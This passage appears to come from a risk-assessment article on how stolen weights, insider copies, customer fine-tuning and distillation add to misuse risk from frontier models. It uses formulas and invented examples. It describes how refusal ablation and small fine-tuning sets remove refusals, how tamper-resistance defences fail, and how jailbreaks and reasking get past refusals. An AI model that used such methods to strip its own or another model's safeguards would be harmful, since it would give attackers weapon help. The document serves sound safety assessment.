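Removing refusals takes some skill but little data. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They also used refusal ablation, which needs no training. In this method, researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals, then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. Ablation reduced the quality of ordinary answers less than fine-tuning did.

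They then multiplied each model's accuracy on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge by the share of harmful requests it answered. For example, a hypothetical model with 70% accuracy would score 3.5% if it answered 5% of harmful requests and 66.5% if it answered 95%. Across two families of models, the gap between scores before and after removing safeguards grew with model size, so refusal training hid the most ability in the largest models, which are also the most worth stealing. The measure is rough because accuracy is based on harmless multiple-choice questions.

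A novice doesn't need these skills if someone else has them and shares the modified model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are publicly available. After a public leak, one capable volunteer could make and share such a version of the stolen model.

The number of would-be attackers who get the model therefore depends mostly on what the thief does with it. The table continues the example of 100 attackers a year. In that example, the safeguarded service alone leads to an expected harm of 0.4D, where D is the damage from one successful attack.

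| What happens to the copy | Attackers who get it | Expected harm per year | Added harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state keeps it | 0 of 100 | 0.4D | 0 |
| A thief sells it to a few buyers | 5 of 100 | 0.78D | 0.03D |
| Somebody publishes it | 100 of 100 | 8D | 0.63D |

The last row is an upper limit. If only half of the attackers got the published copy running, the expected harm would be 4.2D a year.

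The zero for a state means only that none of the 100 novices benefits. The state may use the copy itself. An assessor needs a separate estimate for that, with its own number of projects, damage per success and chance of success without the model. A state with its own experts and AI models may gain little from a stolen one. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel biological or chemical weapons. The state's copy can also leak.

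Thieves are likely to differ in what they do with a copy, which changes whose thefts matter most. In the invented laboratory from the section on outsiders, states account for 0.080 of the 0.102 thefts a year. If states and corporate spies publish 2% of what they steal, criminal groups 30% and opportunists 50%, the rate of public leaks is about 0.006 a year, and states cause just over a quarter of them. An assessor of harm by novices may therefore learn more from studying criminals and careless insiders than from studying intelligence services.

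In both known leaks, of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu, the weights were published. This is weak evidence of what thieves usually do, because a theft may go unnoticed if the thief keeps the copy private.

Anthropic treats theft for private use and theft followed by wide circulation as separate threats, and considers both unlikely. It reasons that wide circulation would require the thief to make the model generally available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. This is a fair argument about a website that sells access, because a hosting company can close it, but it is weaker for a file that people pass between private computers, as Meta found with LLaMA.

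### How far behind open-weight models are

The uplift from a stolen copy shrinks when a developer releases the weights of an equally capable model, because attackers can download that one instead. How soon this happens depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

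The four-month figure comes from a lenient test, which a model can pass while probably still being behind. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times on resampled data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months is a better starting point than four for an assessor estimating when an open-weight model will be as capable.

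Epoch AI gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers optimise more heavily for the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the comparison omits some models that a thief could steal.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own comparison for hacking in July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had them attempt whole attacks on simulated networks. One of these attacks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5,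 released just under seven months earlier, on the simulated networks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI counts the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used only a few of them. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than measured. The result also predates any open-weight counterpart to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought sharp gains in hacking ability in April 2026. AISI warns that the figures do not show whether open-weight models will make similar gains.

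Other measurements of hacking ability give similar or somewhat longer lags. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. A newer figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*, October 2026). But average lags are a poor guide to the hardest skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on turning browser flaws into working attacks. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

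None of these hacking results carries over to biology, as AISI points out, and Epoch AI's index combines many abilities. An assessor concerned with biological weapons therefore has to compare the developer's model directly with the best open-weight models on biological tests.

The lag also depends on decisions by the companies that publish weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. A two-week delay hardly matters, but if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing such models, a stolen copy could keep its advantage for years.

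### From the lag to expected unprotected months

Let L be the lead, the number of months between the day a developer has finished weights and the day somebody publishes an equally capable model. A theft in month t leaves L − t months in which the copy is better than anything freely available. If outsiders steal the model at a rate of h a year, or h/12 a month, the expected number of unprotected months is

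∫ (h/12)(L − t) dt, from t = 0 to L, which equals h × L² / 24

With h at 10% a year, a 4-month lead gives 0.1 × 16 / 24, or about 0.07 months, and a 12-month lead gives 0.6 months. Tripling the lead multiplies the result by nine because thieves have more time to steal the weights and each stolen copy stays useful for longer.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag in months | Unprotected months at h = 10% |
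|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, lenient rule | 4 | 0.07 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, stricter rule | 6 | 0.15 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 | 0.14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | 0.15 to 0.20 |

The formula slightly overstates the total when thefts are likely, because it counts a second theft as starting a new period. At 10% a year and a 12-month lead, the formula gives 0.6 and the exact figure is 0.58. At 50% a year, the formula gives 3 and the exact figure is 2.6.

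Two corrections have a larger effect. First, the published lags start from the release date, but a thief can take a model as soon as it exists. If a developer keeps the finished weights for two months before release, a 4-month lag becomes a 6-month lead, and the expected unprotected time rises from 0.07 to 0.15 months. Second, the formula covers only one model. A developer that replaces its best model every four months, and has a four-month lead each time, has three such periods a year and a total of 0.2 expected unprotected months.

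The assessor converts unprotected months into harm by multiplying them by the added harm per month for each thing a thief might do with the copy. If every theft ended in publication, 0.2 expected unprotected months would add about 0.13D a year. If 6% of thefts did, and the other thieves shared their copies with nobody, the same 0.2 months would add less than 0.01D a year. An assessor who gets a result this small should redo the calculation with a longer lead before relying on it.

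The danger remains after open-weight models catch up with the stolen one. In the equations of Clymer and colleagues, a new open-weight model raises p_none, the chance of success without the developer's assistant, until it equals p_pre, the chance with an unprotected copy. The stolen copy then provides no uplift, because attackers are just as likely to succeed without it. In an example from Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers also lose little by switching to an open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, refused few requests, and AISI got past those refusals by asking again.

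Wallace and colleagues therefore advise weighing absolute risk alongside the added risk. If each developer compares its model only with the best one already available, a series of releases can raise the danger to a severe level even though no single release appears to add much. Running a model of a given capability also takes less powerful hardware over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier models' performance within a year or less.

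### Protection built into the weights

Stolen weights keep any safeguards the developer trained into them, but a thief can reverse most kinds quickly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make it hard to restore a model's dangerous abilities through later fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two well-known methods, TAR and SEAM, remain brittle against simple variations of known attacks. Both methods also assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model, but an attacker could instead use refusal ablation, which changes the weights without any training.

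Claims about tamper-resistance methods are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to standardise the tests, and its first round tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Until developers report results on a common test like this, an assessor should give no credit to a tamper-resistance claim that rests only on attacks the developer chose.

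Removing dangerous material before training works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data and compared the resulting models with ones protected by other means. The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about the removed subject, and they kept their general knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that they also withstood 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biological-threat text. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters.

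That much fine-tuning is cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even when models resist thousands of steps, such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A thief able to steal frontier weights could spend at least ten thousand times as much on a budget in the low millions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering defeats a cheap attack on a small model, but not how well it would protect a large model against an expensive attack.

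Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, raised the cost further by combining filtering with active suppression. While the model learned from filtered data, they regularly adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. If overcoming filtering alone costs an attacker tens of dollars, 20 times that is still at most about $2,000, although this model had only a billion parameters and the cost would grow with model size.

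Developers of large models filter their training data less thoroughly than researchers did in these experiments. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction, the same further training to remove refusals. The two models then performed about equally well on biology tests, so the reduction had no clear effect on dangerous ability.

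Anthropic also removed some dangerous material from the training data of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the February 2026 report, this somewhat lowered the model's scores on tests for novel weapons, but a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly use fine-tuning to "effectively undo this removal". The measured scores are therefore too low for an estimate that includes theft, and p_pre for the thief should come from a model in which the developer has tried to restore the removed knowledge.

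Built-in protection still has some value, because undoing it takes time. If a thief needs r months to restore the missing ability, the lead in the formula shrinks from L to L − r:

h × (L − r)² / 24

With a theft rate of 10% and r at one month, the expected unprotected time falls by 44% for a 4-month lead, from 0.067 to 0.038 months, and by 16% for a 12-month lead, from 0.60 to 0.50 months. If r exceeds the lead L, the thief never gains anything over people who use open-weight models.

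The delay applies once per copy of the weights, however many attackers use it. After a public leak, one person can restore the ability and publish the repaired weights, so no other attacker has to repeat the work. An assessor should therefore base r on the most capable person likely to try, even when the rest of the estimate is about novices.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company estimated the risk of misuse. They assumed that attackers had the weights and could fine-tune them without limit, so their conclusion does not depend on preventing theft or controlling fine-tuning.

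OpenAI researchers imagined a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialised data and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. In that role, they used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods. They first rewarded the larger version of gpt-oss, with about 120 billion parameters, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero without loss of general ability.

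For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it expert questions, including some that involved finding errors another OpenAI model had planted in published laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, with access to a command line and the usual hacking tools, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

The biology results show that testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. On long-form questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above 20%, which OpenAI uses as its baseline for human experts. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. Compared with a version of OpenAI's o3 model that did not refuse, it did slightly better on one of the four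 internal tests and worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

These results also give a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, less than four months before gpt-oss. But the same closed laboratory built both models, so the comparison is little evidence of how quickly other open-weight developers would catch up.

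Fine-tuning added almost nothing to hacking ability. The model already answered every request in the hacking tests, so training away refusals did not help, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. It scored below o3 on every test, and all models scored zero in the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues calculated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

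OpenAI compared these results with its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It had already placed o3 below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group judged the fine-tuned model to be below it too, in biology, chemistry and hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights might add a small amount of biological risk.

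The study has gaps, several of which OpenAI acknowledges. The training data were small and covered only some of the skills an attacker would need. The researchers did not restore the biological texts that OpenAI had removed, which might have helped the model more than reinforcement learning did. They gave the model simple tools, while other researchers have had better results from systems that split a task among several agents. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to release the model.

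People also have years to find better ways of using a published model. In the Lyptus Research study that The Decoder describes, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. Wallace and colleagues tried several ways of using more computing power per task and gained at most four percentage points on the hacking tests, but they were testing a weaker model with the methods of mid-2025.

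As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Developers of closed models could run them too. If the fine-tuned version stays below the dangerous level, theft and customer fine-tuning add little to the estimate for that harm, and the assessor can give the theft rate less attention. Many current models would probably fail, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. The test is still useful for a model that fails, because it supplies the p_pre for a thief, which tests of an ordinary helpful-only model understate.

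## Adding the routes into one estimate

An assessor who has figures for theft, insiders and fine-tuning still has to put them on the same scale as the red team's result. One formula does this for the expected harm in a year, R:

R = U × [r + (1 − r) × s]

U is the harm that attackers would cause in a year if the model had no safeguards, and r is the fraction of that harm that remains on the service the red team tested. In the earlier invented example, safeguards cut the expected harm from 8D to 0.4D a year, so U is 8D and r is 5%. Finally, s is how often attackers can route around the safeguards. Several of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.

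The formula is an average over attackers and days. With probability s, a route is open to a random attacker on a random day of the year, and that attacker causes harm at the unprotected rate U. With probability 1 − s, the attacker has to use the tested service and causes harm at the rate rU. The average is sU + (1 − s)rU, which rearranges to the formula above.

To find s, the assessor multiplies three numbers for each route and adds up the products:

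s = sum over all routes of q × a × e

- q is the chance that the route opens during the year
- a is the share of attackers who can use it once it is open
- e is the fraction of the year for which it stays open

The sections "Estimating the chance that outsiders take the model", "Insiders, contractors and users exempted from safeguards" and "Fine-tuning offered to customers" explain how to estimate q. The section "How much harm stolen weights would allow, and for how long" covers a and e for stolen copies.

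The sum is an approximation, because it counts an attacker twice when two routes are open to the same person at once. If the routes are independent, the exact form is

s = 1 − (1 − q₁a₁e₁) × (1 − q₂a₂e₂) × …

### A worked total

The inputs in this table are invented.

| Route | q | a | e | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 5% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.75% |
| Copying by insiders | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.25% |
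| Fine-tuning API | 50% | 10% | 0.4 | 2.00% |
| All routes (s) | | | | 3.00% |

For the copied weights, e is 0.5 because a theft that is equally likely on any day of the year leaves half the year remaining on average. For the fine-tuning API, e is 0.4, which assumes the provider takes about five months to notice and close a gap in its screening.

If U is 100 units of harm and r is 5%, the total is

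R = 100 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03] = 7.85

The developer's safeguard-based estimate would be 5. The exact form gives 2.98% for s and a total of 7.83, so the approximation introduces almost no error here.

If the developer makes its safeguards ten times better, r falls to 0.5% and the safeguard-based estimate falls from 5 to 0.5, but the total falls only to 3.5. Even perfect safeguards on the service would leave a total of 3, because they don't affect the 3% of cases in which attackers bypass them.

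The routes add as much harm as the protected service when

s = r / (1 − r)

With r at 5%, this break-even value is 5.3%, so the service is still the larger source of harm in the example. With r at 0.5%, the break-even value is 0.5%, and the routes cause six times as much harm as the service. For a developer with s at 3%, the routes become the larger source once r drops below about 2.9%.

In the first version of the example, cutting r by one percentage point saves 0.97 units and cutting s by one point saves 0.95. A developer choosing between more work on classifiers and more work on security can therefore compare which one-point cut takes fewer resources.

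The total also covers only one year. Copies stolen in the first year may still circulate in the second, and would then be available for all of it. With the same inputs, s would rise to about 4.9% in the second year and the total to 9.7. The increase matters only if the stolen model is still better than anything people can download. That is unlikely for most abilities, given the recent lag of four to seven months.

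### Routes on which some safeguards still work

The formula treats everyone who uses a route as completely unprotected against. That is right for stolen weights but too pessimistic for a tuned model behind working classifiers. In the earlier example, attackers who used such a model caused 1D of harm a year, or 12.5% of the unprotected 8D. An assessor can give each route its own remaining fraction, rᵢ:

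R = U × [r + sum over all routes of qᵢaᵢeᵢ × (rᵢ − r)]

If every rᵢ is 100%, this is the original formula.

The same adjustment lets the estimate include distillation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, a copy's capabilities depend partly on how many of the original's answers the copier collects and how much computing power goes into training. A distilled copy therefore gets an rᵢ below 100%. Here rᵢ has an invented value of 25%, with q at 80%, a at 10% and e at 0.5.

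| Route | q × a × e | Remaining fraction rᵢ | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.75% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Copying by insiders | 0.25% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning with classifiers running | 2.00% | 12.5% | 0.15 |
| Distilled copy | 4.00% | 25% | 0.80 |

The total is now 6.9. Distillation, which the simpler sum left out, is now the largest route, and fine-tuning has fallen from largest to smallest. If a thief trains the model for the harmful task, rᵢ can exceed 100%.

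### Displacement toward theft

The inputs affect one another. When a developer closes one route, some of the people who would have used it give up and others look for another way in. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive because of stricter customer checks, limits on zero data retention (deals under which Anthropic does not keep a customer's traffic) and defences against distillation.

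In the example, closing the fine-tuning API takes two points off s and lowers the total from 7.85 to 5.95. If the closure also raised the chance of theft from 5% to 10%, the total would be 6.66, and displacement would cancel more than a third of the reduction. The chance of theft would have to reach about 18% before closing the API did more harm than good, and an increase that large seems unlikely from closing one service.

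The effect also depends on who switches from fine-tuning to theft. A novice who can no longer buy fine-tuning cannot steal the weights instead. Competitors, states and organised criminals might, but a competitor that steals a model to copy it has little reason to share it. Its theft would raise q but lower the average a, so the harm from novices might hardly change. Displacement toward theft therefore matters more in estimates of misuse by well-resourced attackers, which have their own U.

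Novices are more likely to move to whatever is easiest to buy. Suppose the developer that made its safeguards ten times better found that attackers who could no longer get anything from the public service turned to the fine-tuning API. If the share of attackers using it rose from 10% to 30%, s would be 7% and the total 7.5. The developer's published figure would have fallen from 5 to 0.5, but the real total only from 7.85 to 7.5. An assessor should re-estimate a for the attackers who remain each time the safeguards improve.

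Routes can also share a cause. A company with careless security is more exposed to outsiders, insiders and gaps that nobody has listed. The plain sum is still an upper limit on s if each product is right, because overlap between routes can only reduce the number of attackers they reach. But evidence about one route is then also evidence about the others. For example, an assessor might think the developer is equally likely to be careful, with s at 1%, or careless, with s at 5%. If an incident then comes to light that is four times as likely at a careless company, the assessor should raise the chance of carelessness to 80%. That raises s from 3% to 4.2% and the total to 9.0, even if the developer has fixed the fault behind the incident.

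### Absolute and marginal accounting

The total of 7.85 counts all harm from these attackers, including harm they would cause without the model. Clymer and colleagues subtract this baseline. If the attackers would cause one unit a year anyway, the model adds 6.85. The routes account for 2.85 before and after the subtraction, so the assessor should subtract the baseline once from the total, not once per route.

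In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Anthropic rated its contribution to the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and believed that this held for both marginal and absolute risk.

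For theft, the two measures can differ a lot because an attacker needs only one sufficiently capable leaked model. If five developers each hold such a model and each has a 5% chance of losing it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The theft row in the table would rise from 0.75% to 3.4%. The same verbal rating can cover both figures, which is one reason to ask for the numbers behind it.

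Marginal accounting changes the estimate most when a good open-weight model is available. Suppose attackers could already cause 60 of the 100 units with a model they can download. No safeguard on the developer's service can then bring the total below 60. A stolen copy adds 40 units for each attacker-year instead of 95, so the routes add 0.03 × 40, or 1.2. An assessor who raises the baseline should not also shorten e because open-weight models have caught up. Both adjustments account for the same fact, so making both would discount the theft twice.

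### Ranges instead of point values

The assessor will know some inputs much better than others. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others keep their original values.

| Input | Original value | Range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction left by safeguards, r | 5% | 2% to 10% | 4.9 to 12.7 |
| Chance of theft | 5% | 1% to 20% | 7.3 to 10.0 |
| Share of attackers who get the stolen copy | 30% | 2% to 100% | 7.2 to 9.5 |
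| Share of attackers who buy fine-tuning | 10% | 2% to 30% | 6.3 to 11.7 |

Setting all four estimates to their low ends gives 2.6, and setting them all to their high ends gives about 25. Neither result is likely, because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. The table is more useful for deciding what to study next. The red team's figure and the number of fine-tuning customers matter more here than the chance of theft, although the chance of theft is the hardest to estimate.

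If each input is given a single value, it should be the average over the input's range, not the most likely value. If the chance of theft is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 20%, the average is 8.7%, and the total is 8.4 instead of 7.85. The high end raises the average, and the effect is large when the range covers a factor of 20.

Anthropic's August estimate for novel biological weapons, according to thezvi, ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Its geometric midpoint is 1 in 1,000, but if every order of magnitude in the range is equally plausible, the average is about 1 in 300, more than three times as high.

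Always choosing the high end isn't a solution. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A developer that had to plan around 25 when its average is about 8 might reasonably stop listening to the assessor.

### Common errors in the sum

When routes overlap, it is easy to count the same case twice. An employee who sells a copy of the weights could appear under both insiders and theft, and a stolen key to an exempted account could appear under both outsiders and exemptions. The simplest rule is to sort cases by what the attacker ends up with (a copy of the weights, an unprotected account or a tuned model) and then by how they got it.

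Jailbreaks cause a subtler version of this error. In its February report, Anthropic repeated an earlier expectation that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By then, it knew of no such jailbreak in at least the previous six months, though fixing the ones it found privately had taken longer than it hoped. The red team looks for jailbreaks too, so r already includes most of the 9.5 to 19 units that would be added by counting these days as a separate route open to everyone for 10% to 20% of the year. The days would also be scattered, so the attacker in the earlier example, who needs 20 days of access, would have to wait 100 to 200 days to get them. Almost no one in the example persists that long. The same reasoning applies to any short opening. If a route closes after two weeks and the work takes three, e should be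 close to zero, unless attackers can finish elsewhere.

Anthropic treats outages of its output classifiers as similar to a jailbreak, but worse. The red team doesn't measure outages, so they do belong in s.

Another mistake is to mix types of attacker. U in the example describes novices. The invented laboratory in the section on outsiders had 0.102 thefts a year, mostly by states that keep what they steal. Criminals publish 30% of their thefts, but applying that share to the whole rate would give 0.031 public leaks a year, five times the correct 0.006. Security claims with a narrow scope can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Anthropic's security programme excludes states, sophisticated insiders and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A low chance of theft by other attackers is a valid input for those attackers, but the excluded groups need their own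 row.

The last common error is to enter "unlikely" as zero. Anthropic's February report lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon, one of them redacted. Besides theft, it calls misuse of an exempted account unlikely, "though not implausible". These judgements may be fair, but if "unlikely" means 5%, three such routes with the same a and e as theft add 2.2 units when r is 0.5%. That is more than four times the harm from the service itself. When a document gives only a word for a probability, an assessor can enter a range such as 1% to 10% and ask the developer to narrow it.

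### What published models and forecasts include

None of the published models described here has all the terms of the formula. Clymer and colleagues have an equation for U and r but nothing for s. They simulate a universal jailbreak but give no probability that one appears.

Anthropic's August report comes closer in form, but it estimates the harm from misaligned models. It splits that risk into terms and factors each into the probability of occurrence, the expected harm if it occurs, and the fraction of that harm that isn't prevented. Theft and fine-tuning would fit the same structure. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) observes that the report treats chemical and biological weapons less formally. thezvi accepts the factoring as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. That objection applies equally to R = U × [r + (1 − r) × s].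 The formula shows which guesses a conclusion depends on, but it doesn't make a guess about theft more accurate. A developer that enters no number for theft is in effect treating it as zero.

Anthropic's forecast for novel weapons, as thezvi describes it, does not distinguish a group using the protected service from one with a stolen copy of the model. Estimating the chance of success separately for each route would fix this. In an invented example, a group has a 1% chance of success through the service, a 10% chance with a stolen copy, and a 5% chance of having a copy. Its overall chance of success is then 1.45%, which is 45% higher than through the service alone.

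Forecasters can supply the same split if they answer separate questions. Forecasters asked only for the yearly risk of a catastrophe from some model will each assume a different, unstated chance that the weights leak, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about security or about biology. It is better to ask for the risk if the weights stay private, the risk if they become public, and the chance that they become public. Answers of 0.2%, 1% and 5% combine to 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 1%, or 0.24%. An expert on pathogens can then estimate the two risks, and an expert on security can estimate the chance that the weights become public.

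### One number or two arguments

A developer can publish a single total, or publish a figure for its safeguards and argue separately that the weights are secure. Anthropic took the second approach in its May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which used one standard for deployment and another for security. In its later recommendations for the industry, Anthropic combined the two in one test, under which developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

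Arguing for each estimate separately has advantages. The red team's figure comes from an experiment that someone else can repeat, while the chance of theft comes mainly from judgement, so their sum is only as reliable as the weaker one. Different people are qualified to check each estimate. A reader who distrusts the developer's view of its own security can also substitute another number. A developer may have good reasons not to publish details of its defences, though it could still publish the probability it derives from them.

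If each argument is checked separately against the developer's whole limit, both can pass even though the total risk is too high. Suppose the limit is 6 units. The safeguard-based estimate of 5 and the 2.85 added by the routes are each below it, but their total is 7.85. This problem is even harder to notice with verbal ratings, because there is no rule for whether two risks rated "low" add up to "low" or "medium".

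A developer can prevent this by dividing the limit in advance. If it allows 4 units for the service and 2 for the routes, r must be at most 4% and s at most about 2.1%. The security team then has its own target, and the two arguments can stay separate without the total exceeding the limit. This works only if someone revises both shares when the model, its customers or its attackers change.

For most decisions the total is the better guide. It is the figure to compare with a limit on harm, and only the total shows when further work on classifiers has stopped paying off. The conditional figure is better for tracking whether a new version's safeguards are stronger than the old one's, since a changed guess about theft would blur that comparison. A developer that publishes the total with its parts gives readers both, and the conditions fit in one sentence:

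"The developer estimates that novices will cause 7.9 units of expected harm in the year after release (range 2.6 to 25). Of these, 5.0 come through the public service as the red team tested it, and 2.9 come through stolen weights, insider copies and customer fine-tuning. The estimate excludes distillation and any state's own use of a stolen copy. The developer will replace the estimate if the safeguards change, customers can fine-tune a newer model, or anyone outside the company obtains the weights."

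## Whether developers state these assumptions

Published safety documents seldom list the assumptions behind a risk estimate in one place. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic spreads them over a section on weapons, an appendix on security and an inventory of its models. Asking the same questions of every document makes it easier to collect the assumptions and compare developers.

1. Does the rating depend on the safeguards, or would it hold if attackers had the model without them?
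2. Does the argument about misuse name theft of the weights as a way to cause the harm?
3. Which thieves does the developer claim to stop?
4. What probability does the developer give for theft, and over what period?
5. Does the argument cover insiders, exempted users and customers who fine-tune?
6. Does the security claim cover everyone who could put a copy into the hands of the feared misusers?
7. What will the developer do if one of these conditions fails?

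An assessor should first check whether the risk rating depends on safeguards. If a model gives attackers no useful help even without safeguards, the rating applies to someone who steals the weights as well as to a customer, unless someone trains new abilities into the model.

A developer's promise of strong security doesn't state how often that security fails, so an assessor can't get a probability of weight theft from it. Redacted text, unlike silence, shows that the developer has at least considered something, but the assessor still needs to allow for the missing information.

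### Ratings based on ability and ratings based on safeguards

In the February report, Anthropic gives one rating for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. It bases the two ratings on different reasons, and weight theft affects them differently.

| Weapons and models | Why Anthropic rates the risk as low or very low | Effect of theft on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons, weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | The models could help little even if attackers had full access | None, unless the thief adds abilities |
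| Known weapons, stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 | Safeguards, vetting and security | The argument fails for anyone with a copy |
| Novel weapons | Even Claude Opus 4.6 is not capable enough | None, unless the thief adds or restores abilities |

The evidence about the weaker models includes a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 without its safeguards scored 42%, about 1.7 times as much, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protection was 2.8 times, but it gave Opus 4 that protection anyway because it could not rule out the need based on other tests.

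Participants used the models without safeguards, so the trial is evidence about what thieves, as well as customers, could do with them. It does not show what a thief could do after training a model further. Anthropic gives every fine-tuned version the same classification as the original model, which is reasonable only if fine-tuning adds little dangerous ability. The same caution applies to novel weapons, because a thief might restore, through further training, the biological knowledge that Anthropic removed from the training data of Opus 4.6.

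### What Anthropic claims about theft

For the stronger models, the rating depends on closing every way around the safeguards. Anthropic lists theft as one of these ways, whether the thief wants a private copy or spreads the model to others. Its May 2025 safeguards report listed the same two cases, so comparing the two documents shows where its confidence changed.

| Way to get sustained help with a weapon | May 2025 | February 2026 |
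|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds a strong universal jailbreak alone | "unlikely" | "plausible", though testers found few |
| The attacker exploits an exempted account | "overall unlikely" | "overall unlikely, though not implausible" |
| The attacker steals the weights for private use | "very challenging for the vast majority of attackers" | "very challenging for the majority of attackers" |
| A thief spreads a version without safeguards | "unlikely" | "unlikely" |
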